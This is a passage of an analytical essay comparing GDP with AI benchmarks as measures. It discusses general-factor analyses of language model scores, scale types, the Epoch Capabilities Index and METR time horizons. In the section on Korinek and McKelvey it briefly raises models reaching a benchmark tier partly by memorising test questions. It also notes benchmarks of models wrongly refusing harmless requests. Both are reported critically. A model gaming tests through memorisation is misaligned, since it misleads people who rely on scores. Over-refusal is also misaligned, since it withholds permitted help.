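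The official figures show a boom during the war and a slump in 1946. Excluding military spending, output was lower in 1944 than in 1941, and the boom came in 1946. Much of the gap depends on whether a tank is counted as a final product, like a loaf, or as a cost of keeping the country going, like the baker's flour. The choice matters a great deal because, according to a VoxEU column, over 36% of estimated GDP went on war goods that would be destroyed, left behind or mothballed. Kuznets thought war output should count because, in a war for survival, victory was as much a purpose of the economy as individual welfare, but Higgs thinks he should have left it out.

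Consumption is a better measure of welfare than total output. In the official series, real consumption rose by about 5% between 1941 and 1944, but the population was growing and price controls hid some of the inflation. Higgs adjusted consumer spending per head using a price index that the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had corrected for the hidden inflation, and found that it fell by more than 6% between 1941 and 1943. Shoppers also couldn't buy new cars, the government rationed petrol and tyres, and the average work week in manufacturing rose from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944.

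Wartime GDP was a very poor guide to how well people lived, but the essay's comparison with the Depression contradicts Higgs, the historian whose work best supports the essay. He estimates that even in 1943, consumption per head was about 2% above its 1939 level. He writes that civilians were probably better off on average during the war than in the 1930s, partly because everybody who wanted work had it. His estimate is uncertain because the price index covers more than consumer goods, and he admits that using it for consumption is a risk.

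The Soviet case is weaker. Econlib gives no figures for the claim about the tsars, and economic historians dispute it. "Barely changed" is hard to defend when life expectancy rose from a little over thirty in the Russian Empire of the 1890s to close to seventy in the Soviet Union of the 1960s, and literacy spread from a minority of the population to nearly everyone. Soviet consumers did put up with shortages and shoddy goods that the output figures didn't reflect.

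Blaming GDP for the Soviet figures is also odd, because for most of its history the Soviet government published a different total, net material product, which left out most services. Western analysts estimated Soviet GNP themselves, but they had to work with an economy in which planners set the prices. Higgs argues that national accounts become more or less arbitrary under such conditions, because prices no longer reflect what people would give up to have one thing rather than another. He was writing about wartime America, but his argument applies more strongly to an economy that planners ran for decades.

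### Is GDP at fault, or its readers?

People still disagree about whether GDP should include government spending. Elon Musk wrote in 2025 that a more accurate GDP would exclude it, since a government can inflate the total by buying things that don't improve anyone's life. Harford replies that GDP measures productive output, whether or not that output does people any good. Under Musk's rule, a taxpayer-funded school would count as producing nothing. Economists trying to stabilise an economy would also be working from a total that left out the government.

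Harford thinks it is a category error to want GDP to count all and only the things that make lives better. He compares this to estimating a person's life expectancy by starting with the market value of their car and making a few adjustments. GDP has faults as a measure of output that statisticians should fix, but changing the formula won't correct the mistake of people who treat it as a measure of welfare.

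This is a good defence of GDP as economists now define it, but that definition was a choice. In 1937 Kuznets wanted estimates that would subtract spending on armaments as a "dis-service". He lost, according to the economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, because the president would soon want a measure of the country's total capacity to produce that didn't show rearmament as a fall in output.

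People can measure welfare separately. Harford suggests asking people about their lives, as the World Happiness Report does. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which is based on consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. If a woman would pay $20 a month to keep a free map app, GDP-B would count that $20, although her use of the app adds nothing to household spending in GDP. The lab estimates such values with large online experiments and plans to cover things like health and clean air. It wants policymakers to use GDP-B alongside other indicators.

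A benchmark's makers can use Harford's defence if they have said what it measures and kept to that. If a reader then takes a score on GSM8K's maths problems as a measure of intelligence, only the reader is at fault. But most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Makers who name a test after reasoning or general intelligence also encourage readers to interpret its scores more broadly.

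### AI in the national accounts

AI's own value is hard to capture in GDP. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, list several ways the national accounts miss it. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so most people were using it free, and the accounts don't explicitly include what they got in household consumption. Firms often get AI inside search engines or office software, where statisticians can't separate it out. Measured output could even fall while people become better off. If a chatbot replaces a paid consultation and sorts patients just as accurately, a transaction disappears from the accounts even though the patients are no worse off. Studies of people at work can measure some of these gains more directly.

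Another difficulty is that products keep improving. Statisticians adjust for quality by estimating what a product with fixed characteristics would cost each year and dividing spending by that price. The blog Conversable Economist gives the example of the US price index for computers, which fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Buyers got better machines rather than spending three-quarters less on each one, so $1,000 spent in 2018 counts as about $4,000 worth of computing at 2005 prices.

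Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, apply this method to AI. They estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. They then add a mark-up for AI services and subtract power and labour, which gives an "AI GDP" of about $250 billion for 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. For inference, which means running finished models to produce answers, the quality adjustment goes like this:

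1. Sort models into tiers by benchmark performance, and find the lowest price in each tier for a million tokens (a token is roughly a word fragment).
2. Follow prices within each tier from month to month. The price of a token at fixed performance fell about 35-fold a year, or 97%.
3. Allow for longer answers. Newer models used about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, and 35 ÷ 2.2 is about 16, so the effective price fell 16-fold a year, or 94%.
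4. Combine this with spending, which grew about 2.45-fold in 2024. Since 2.45 × 16 is about 39, quality-adjusted output grew roughly 39-fold.

The output of model training grew more slowly, about ninefold a year. Combining the two gives growth in AI production of more than 2,000% a year.

Converted to 2023 dollars, Korinek and McKelvey's real AI GDP for 2025 is about $31 trillion, more than the entire US economy produced in 2023. Customers didn't pay anything close to that, and they wouldn't have. The figure comes from valuing a huge number of cheap answers at prices chained back to 2023, when customers would have bought only a small fraction of them. Conversable Economist makes the related point that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some level and much less beyond it, so a 2,000% rise in output does not mean that value rose as much.

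Korinek and McKelvey call the link between benchmark performance and economic value uncertain, and they don't claim that mismeasured AI materially affects headline GDP today. As an upper bound, they calculate that the quality gains would have added four percentage points to US growth in 2025 if those gains had passed directly into final output.

Step 1 matters most for the argument about benchmarks because it uses benchmark scores to determine which models count as equally good. If cheap new models reach a tier partly by remembering test questions, the price of real ability has fallen by less than the index shows. If the models reaching a tier each year were only half as useful as the ones they undercut, the 16-fold fall in price would be eightfold, and the 39-fold growth in output would be about 20-fold. Growth would still be extraordinary, as Korinek and McKelvey argue. But the 2,000% figure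 isn't independent evidence that benchmark scores track something real, because it was calculated using those scores.

### How far the comparison goes

Like a price index, a benchmark depends on weights that somebody chooses, such as how many items concern algebra. A written exam leaves out whatever an examiner can't easily mark, much as GDP leaves out housework. New goods can also distort a price index. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that the telecommunications part of the US CPI ran 2.3 percentage points a year too high because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones. Benchmark makers face a similar problem when models outgrow a test and the old scores can't be compared directly with the new ones.

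Even so, GDP is in a much stronger position than most benchmarks. Governments share a rulebook, the System of National Accounts, which they revise in public. Coyle and Poquiz report that the 2025 edition classifies AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset, valued at what it cost to produce. Still, Kuznets, Epstein and Jenks (1941), in *Concept of National Income*, treated national income as an "appraisal notion", with terms that were widely agreed on but disputed at the edges. With "intelligence", people also disagree about the core meaning.

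GDP also has prices as a common unit. They are imperfect, as the war showed, but in a working market they roughly reflect how many loaves people would give up for a car. No such exchange rate exists between a right answer in chemistry and a right answer in law. Averaging the two scores sets the rate at one to one, often without any argument for doing so. A benchmark maker could weight tasks by what employers pay for them, but the result would measure economic usefulness, and calling it intelligence would need a separate argument.

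Intelligence also differs from GDP in that it is supposed to help cause right answers, while GDP is a total of things like cars and haircuts and does not cause them. Borsboom and colleagues require that kind of causal link for a test to be valid. A total can be useful without it, so the success of GDP does not show that an average of benchmark scores measures intelligence, however carefully the average is constructed.

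Inflation is a closer match because it is a rise that many prices share. Economists can tell it from a jump in the price of petrol by checking whether other prices rose too. Researchers can similarly check whether models that do better on one benchmark also do better on the others.

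## Does a common factor across benchmarks amount to general intelligence?

Researchers have repeatedly found that models that do better on one benchmark generally do better on others. This is the best reply to the map-territory objection, because if a score reflected only familiarity with one set of questions, we would have no particular reason to expect a model that was good at grade-school maths to be good at American history. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that all 66 pairwise correlations were positive.

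People show the same pattern. Those with better verbal skills also tend to have better memories and do better on spatial puzzles. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and many explain it by general intelligence. If the pattern is evidence of general intelligence in people, defenders of benchmarks can ask why it shouldn't be in machines.

### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single unobserved variable, which he called *g*, explained the correlations among mental tests. Researchers look for such a variable in a table of scores with one row per person (or model) and one column per test.

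1. Rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and the same spread.
2. Work out the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. This sum is the first principal component.

Suppose three tests each correlate at 0.6 with the other two. After rescaling, each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first principal component weights the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, so this one score accounts for 2.2 ÷ 3, or about 73%, of the total.

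That percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*. Three unrelated tests would still give 33%, and ten tests that correlate at 0.6 would give 64%, compared with 73% for three. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the part of each test's variance that is error or peculiar to that test. In the three-test example, the general factor correlates at √0.6, or about 0.77, with each test and explains 60% of the variance. Papers on AI use both methods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

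*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the main evidence for *g* in people, which goes beyond a single table of correlations. General factors from test sets built by different psychologists correlate above 0.95. The factor also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Unlike shoe size, *g* therefore supports the varied predictions that Cronbach and Meehl wanted.

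### The same correlations without a single ability

Even so, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor need not come from one general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small abilities that vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 600 of them. Two tests will share about 360 abilities, because about 60% of the 600 in the first test are also in the second. If a test score is the sum of the abilities it draws on, the correlation between the two tests is about 360 ÷ 600 = 0.6.

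Three such tests give a first component with 73% of the variance, as before, but no ability in the model accounts for more than one six-hundredth of the variance in any test. If the tests draw on different proportions of the abilities, *p* for one and *q* for another, they correlate at about √(*pq*). A single factor would produce the same correlation if its loadings (its correlations with the two tests) were √*p* and √*q*, so nobody could tell from the correlations alone which explanation is correct.

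In Thomson's model, the general factor is roughly the sum of all a person's small abilities. That sum could be worth knowing, as GDP is, but it would not explain why anyone got a question right.

The model applies easily to language models. A maths word problem requires reading English, following an instruction, doing some arithmetic and giving the answer in the right form. A history question requires most of the same skills, but not arithmetic. Scores on maths and history benchmarks would therefore correlate even if these skills were all separate.

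Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads more learns more words, which makes reading easier. In their model, each ability has its own limit but can grow beyond it with support from the others. Suppose each of three abilities ends up at its own limit plus a quarter of the combined level of the other two. Even if the three limits are unrelated, the abilities' final levels correlate at about 0.64.

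Mutualism would matter in practice, because improving one ability would improve the others. Something similar could happen in AI if learning to write code also makes a model better at maths. But the general factor would again result from many abilities improving one another, rather than being an ability that came first and caused them.

### Gould's charge of reification

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on *g* in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, treating an abstraction as a real thing. One of his examples was a list of quantities that had all risen over the years, including his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle. These quantities correlate strongly and would produce a large first component, but nobody would infer that a single force drives them all.

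Gould also argued that one can accept the mathematics without accepting *g*. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone had divided the same correlations into several "primary abilities", such as verbal and spatial ability, with no dominant general factor. Both solutions fitted the data, so Gould thought that neither was proof of a real thing in the head.

Intelligence researchers had good answers to parts of this. Arthur Jensen replied in 1982 that scientists routinely propose things they can't see, such as Mendelian genes, to explain what they can. Others pointed out that Thurstone's primary abilities correlated with one another, so a general factor reappeared one level up. Krakauer describes how John Carroll later surveyed many such studies and arrived at a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrow ones at the bottom.

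Jensen was right that *g* is a legitimate hypothesis. But biologists accepted genes because breeding experiments, and later chemistry, supported them better than any rival explanation. Correlations among tests don't give *g* that kind of support, because Thomson's model and mutualism also predict them. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, which hardly anyone disputes, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes the pattern. According to the sampling and mutualism theories, no such capacity exists. Gould's charge is fair against anyone who treats the pattern as proof of the capacity.

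### A factor describes differences

A general factor summarises how the members of a group differ, so it can't measure how able any of them is. If three weak models score 2%, 4% and 6% on every benchmark, the first component explains 100% of the variance in their scores. The same is true if three excellent models score 94%, 96% and 98% on every benchmark. An ability that all the models have to the same degree adds nothing to the factor, however important it is.

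Ilić and Gignac accept this consequence. They note that researchers have reported general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. They also cite a proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the positive correlations, regardless of the systems' level of ability. This matches how psychologists use "general intelligence", but most people in AI use AGI to mean a high level of ability, often a human level. A strong general factor is not evidence that models have reached that level.

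Models may also differ because of something other than what makes them work. If cars of the same make carry different amounts of petrol, the differences in how far they can travel come almost entirely from the petrol, though none would move without an engine. For language models, an obvious candidate for the source of the differences is size. Researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets inside a model. Suppose three skills are unrelated except that each correlates at 0.77 with size. The skills will correlate with one another at 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.6, and their first component will account for 73% of the variance. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could have the same effect.

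### What the early studies of language models found

These questions matter because people already use the correlations to give each model a single score. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that professional standards for human tests ask for evidence about a test's internal structure before anyone treats a total score as a summary of ability.

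The first attempt to provide such evidence for language models found three factors rather than a single dominant one. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed results from HELM, a large collection of language benchmarks, and identified the factors as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, reports that the study covered only 29 models, that its statistical fit was below the usual standard, and that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Burnell and colleagues warned that the results of any factor analysis depend on which tasks go into it.

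Ilić and Gignac had far more models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and removed near-copies, which left 591. They expected their 12 tests to fall into four groups that psychologists recognise in people (reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects), with a general factor above them.

The four-group model failed. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% typical in people, and the only remaining group combined reading with subject knowledge. Some tests fitted their labels badly. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene, was supposed to test reasoning, as was GSM8K, but the two correlated at only 0.58. HellaSwag correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with tests of subject knowledge and at 0.95 with a reading test.

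The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. That doesn't mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Longer tests contain less random error and so correlate more strongly, and the median test here had about 300 items. Among the six shortest tests, the average was 0.63. The tests were also all text-based, with none on spatial ability or memory span, and similar tests correlate more strongly than varied ones. But verbal tests alone correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so test length and similarity may not explain the whole gap.

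Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and declined to call it general intelligence. They thought it might reflect achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training, rather than an ability to deal with new problems, but their tests couldn't separate the two.

A more recent analysis has the same ambiguity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper describes this both as strong evidence for a general capability and as a limitation of current evaluation, since many of the benchmarks measure the same thing. These descriptions may both be right, but agreement among benchmarks that overlap this much is weaker evidence for a general capability than agreement among independent tests would be.

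### Are newer models just better at everything?

Gould's cheese and turtle example raises a real concern for AI, because benchmark scores have also risen together over time. Krakauer tested this on 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of maths, coding, science and general knowledge. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. To remove the trend over time, which explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model was above or below the line.

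After adjusting for the models' age, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. Most of the correlation remained, unlike the link between shoe size and reading, so release date alone does not produce the general factor. However, nineteen models is a small sample, and models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

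Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities lie beneath the general factor. When he removed the first component, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But arithmetic explains that average. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. Five such remainders with similar spreads will correlate at −0.25 on average, whatever the benchmarks measure.

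Among the exceptions, competition maths and graduate-level science were still correlated (0.59), as were grade-school maths and coding (0.53). These pairings could reflect distinct abilities, but confirming that would take many more models. Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived has even less evidence behind it. He calculated the factor's 64% share in his latest period from only four models, and he says the sample can't settle the matter.

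### Taking size out

Kearns examined the role of model size in a much larger sample of 4,395 open models. All had results on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied puzzles, which he grouped into 19 tasks such as counting objects and detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size.

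He then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, which changes the ordinary analysis in two ways. It lets an AI model's size affect the hidden abilities that produce the scores, and it replaces straight lines with S-shaped curves, since a score can't fall much below the rate for guessing or rise above 100%. Three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting, the second on sarcasm and common-sense reasoning about causes, and the third on puzzles that require keeping track of many steps.

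Kearns's other results weaken this apparently serious evidence against a general factor. When he fitted a version with the curves but without size, the factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. So the split seems to come mostly from the curves, not from allowing for size. The three new factors also correlate with size about as strongly as the old one did. Since they all rise with size, they should tend to rise together, as Thurstone's primary abilities did.

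Kearns's predictions also leave the question open. He left out one task at a time and used the factors from the rest to predict the AI models' scores on it. His factor model did better than one based on principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance.

Kearns's simplest calculation may be the most informative. The average correlation across the 19 tasks was 0.64 before he allowed for model size and 0.48 afterwards, so most of the correlation remains. The rest could still have an explanation other than general intelligence. The number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on or how good that text was. Many models on the leaderboard may also be near-copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their original list, partly for that reason, while Kearns kept every model with complete results.

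Size and general ability also need not be rival explanations. Larger models may score better because their size gives them more general ability, in which case removing the effect of size also removes some of that ability. Similarly, adjusting pianists' marks for years of practice would leave the marks with less in common, but it wouldn't show that the pianists had no skill. However, the statistics would look much the same if size improved a hundred separate skills at once. Kearns acknowledges that his data are purely observational and can't show what causes what.

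### When a reasoning test and a knowledge test agree too well

The most thorough check so far is Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of aspects of safety such as bias. They dropped four that no longer separated the models and four that were too sensitive to answer format, leaving 48. They then labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, and tested whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

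Except in summarisation, a benchmark often agreed as closely with benchmarks of other capabilities as with others meant to measure the same capability. In particular, reasoning benchmarks could not be told apart from knowledge benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues confirmed this with answers to individual items. They analyzed each pair of benchmarks in two ways using item response theory, which estimates ability and item difficulty together from right and wrong answers. One analysis gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two analyses predicted held-back answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the prediction by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. A second ability was therefore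 no more useful across reasoning and knowledge than within reasoning.

The method can detect differences between abilities. Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that do well on the first kind tend to do badly on the second, and treating the two kinds as measuring separate abilities improved prediction by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. The method's failure to separate reasoning from knowledge is therefore unlikely to be due only to low sensitivity.

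Some of the agreement between benchmarks came from how they were scored. Desai and colleagues compared three formats among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key exactly, and free answers graded by another language model. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests.

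Most of this effect seems to come from language models acting as graders, because multiple choice and exact matching were not clearly separate. It is still a problem for reading a common factor as intelligence, because skill at one answer format would raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once, and factor analysis would count that skill as part of the general factor. All the tasks in Kearns's sample were multiple choice.

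BBQ, a test of social bias, is the clearest case of a benchmark with the wrong label. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a new model. Readers may therefore mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

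Desai and colleagues caution that their comparisons between concepts don't control for a single dominant dimension of general ability, which could raise scores on many benchmarks whatever they were designed to measure. They suggest that future studies remove the first principal component and check whether reasoning and knowledge are then distinguishable. This is especially important for their sample because the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes almost any two abilities look closely related.

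These results give some support to the idea of general intelligence, since scores on different tests should correlate if they all depend on one general ability. But if scores on reasoning and knowledge tests correlate for that reason, a developer can't cite a high score on a reasoning test as evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

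## How much more able is a model that scores ten points higher?

If one general ability does lie behind benchmark scores, a model that scores 70% probably has more of it than a model that scores 60%. How much more is a separate question, which people answer, often without noticing, whenever they call a new model a big leap or say that progress is slowing down.

Whether such claims make sense depends on the type of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of values means anything. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may have lost by a metre or a lap. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as big as the one from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be described as a multiple of another. For example,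 a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

A benchmark score is on a ratio scale as long as it means only the share of items a model got right. Reading it as a measure of ability creates a problem. Suppose a company releases three models a year apart, and they score 20%, 40% and 60% on the same test. Measured in points, progress is steady. But someone could just as well count right answers per wrong answer, or how many times the score has doubled.

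| | First model | Second model | Third model | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Right answers per wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Doublings of the score since the first model | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.58 |

The models are in the same order in all three rows. In the second row progress becomes twice as fast, and in the third it slows by about 40%. If scores show only the order of the models' abilities, we can't use the scores to choose between the rows.

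### How the choice of tasks stretches the scale

Lizka Vaintrob calls this the Y-axis problem, after the vertical axis on charts of AI progress. She argues that a typical benchmark is a loose assortment of tasks scored by a rule such as "fraction completed". Whoever chooses the tasks also decides, usually without meaning to, how many points each range of ability takes up. She compares the result to a reflection in a funhouse mirror.

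High jumping is a useful comparison because we can measure the ability itself in centimetres. If an organiser sets 20 bars between 1.50 and 1.60 metres and only five more between 1.60 and 2.00, and scores jumpers by the share of bars they clear, a jumper who improves from 1.50 to 1.60 metres goes from 0% to 80%. Improving by another 40 centimetres would be a far greater achievement but would add only 20 points, so on a chart of her scores she would appear to have hit a plateau.

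AI ability has no unit comparable to the centimetre. In one of Vaintrob's examples, a model's score on a set of 300 maths problems rises by 20 points, which means it solves 60 more problems. A new training method may have made the model much better at maths, or the model may have learned one skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems. Someone has to look at the problems to find out which happened.

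Benchmark makers have to choose between sensitivity and range. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive to small differences, but only within a narrow range of ability. Questions of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but leave so few at each level that the results are noisy.

Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) points out that a score reflects ability only if it tracks whatever the test measures, and that in turn tracks what people care about. Even if both relationships are loose, the score can show who is probably better. But equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability only if both relationships are nearly exact. They are in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Football has no natural scale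 for comparing the gap between Zinedine Zidane and an average professional with the gap between that professional and a child in a playground. Running speed is easy to measure and helps a footballer, but running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better.

### The curve inside the Epoch index

Combining many benchmarks might cancel out their separate distortions. Vaintrob doubts it, because benchmark makers share habits, and twenty benchmarks with the same trend may be worth only about three independent ones. The ECI is a serious attempt all the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which rests on one equation:

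score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α (alpha) is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the expected score is 50%.

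Inverting the curve converts scores into distances. On a benchmark with α = 1, a score of 88% puts a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is about 0.88. A score of 27% puts a model 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is about 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them by finding the values that came closest to reproducing 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method works because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. If one model took an easy test and a second took a hard one, a third model that took both lets the fit place all of them on the same scale.

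The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The paper gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, this change doesn't affect whether one gap is bigger than another.

The gain in ability depends on which curve relates ability to scores. With the logistic curve and α = 1, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to 0.41 units of ability, and a rise from 88% to 98% corresponds to 1.90, nearly five times as much. But Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, which makes any ten-point rise on a given benchmark the same gain in ability. It fitted about as well as the curve, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that the fit explains) of 0.868 against 0.864. We therefore can't tell from the data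 whether the second gain was five times as large as the first or equal to it.

The practical effect on the index is smaller than this example suggests. Lewis thinks another plausible curve would change some of the finer gaps between models but not the broad picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If each curve could have its own shape, the method would recover the order of the models but not definite distances between them.

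Epoch AI describes its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that a single score means nothing in isolation, and that other things people care about need not change linearly with ECI.

One comparison counts against the claim about impressiveness. When Ho and colleagues included older models, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The second jump was about 1.6 times the first, although many people had been less impressed by it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the intervals are artefacts of the modelling, so there was no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions. Public reaction is an imprecise measure, but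 Epoch hasn't offered another way to check that two 10-point jumps far apart on the scale are equal.

### Hours as units of ability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that needs no explanation. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation goes roughly like this:

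1. Hire skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For some, METR has to rely on estimates.
2. Have the AI model attempt each task six times in a harness.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

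The curve is

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and α determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI equation again, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The difference is that METR measures difficulty with a clock, while Epoch infers it from the scores. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon, α is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. The model's chance of success is then 73% on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 27% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 46 minutes.

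METR (2026) describes a model's horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. This is different from the length of time the model can work by itself, and METR adds that models usually finish much faster than people. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

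*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Plotted in hours, the horizon curves steeply upwards, while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line. Lewis argues that the two charts show the same progress on different vertical axes. The evidence supports him. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85), and when Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon.

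The percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes carries most of the same information as its time horizon. Lewis estimates that the horizon roughly doubles with every six points on that score, so a model that scores ten points higher has a horizon about three times as long. *How to game the METR plot* also suggests that horizons may add little information beyond benchmark accuracy, and criticizes METR's data for having only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of 2025 models fell.

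Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719 minutes. If hours were units of ability, this gain of 426 minutes would count for more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is odd for a single version upgrade. The upgrade looks much more ordinary when counted in doublings, because it is worth 1.3, while the climb from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5 took more than eight.

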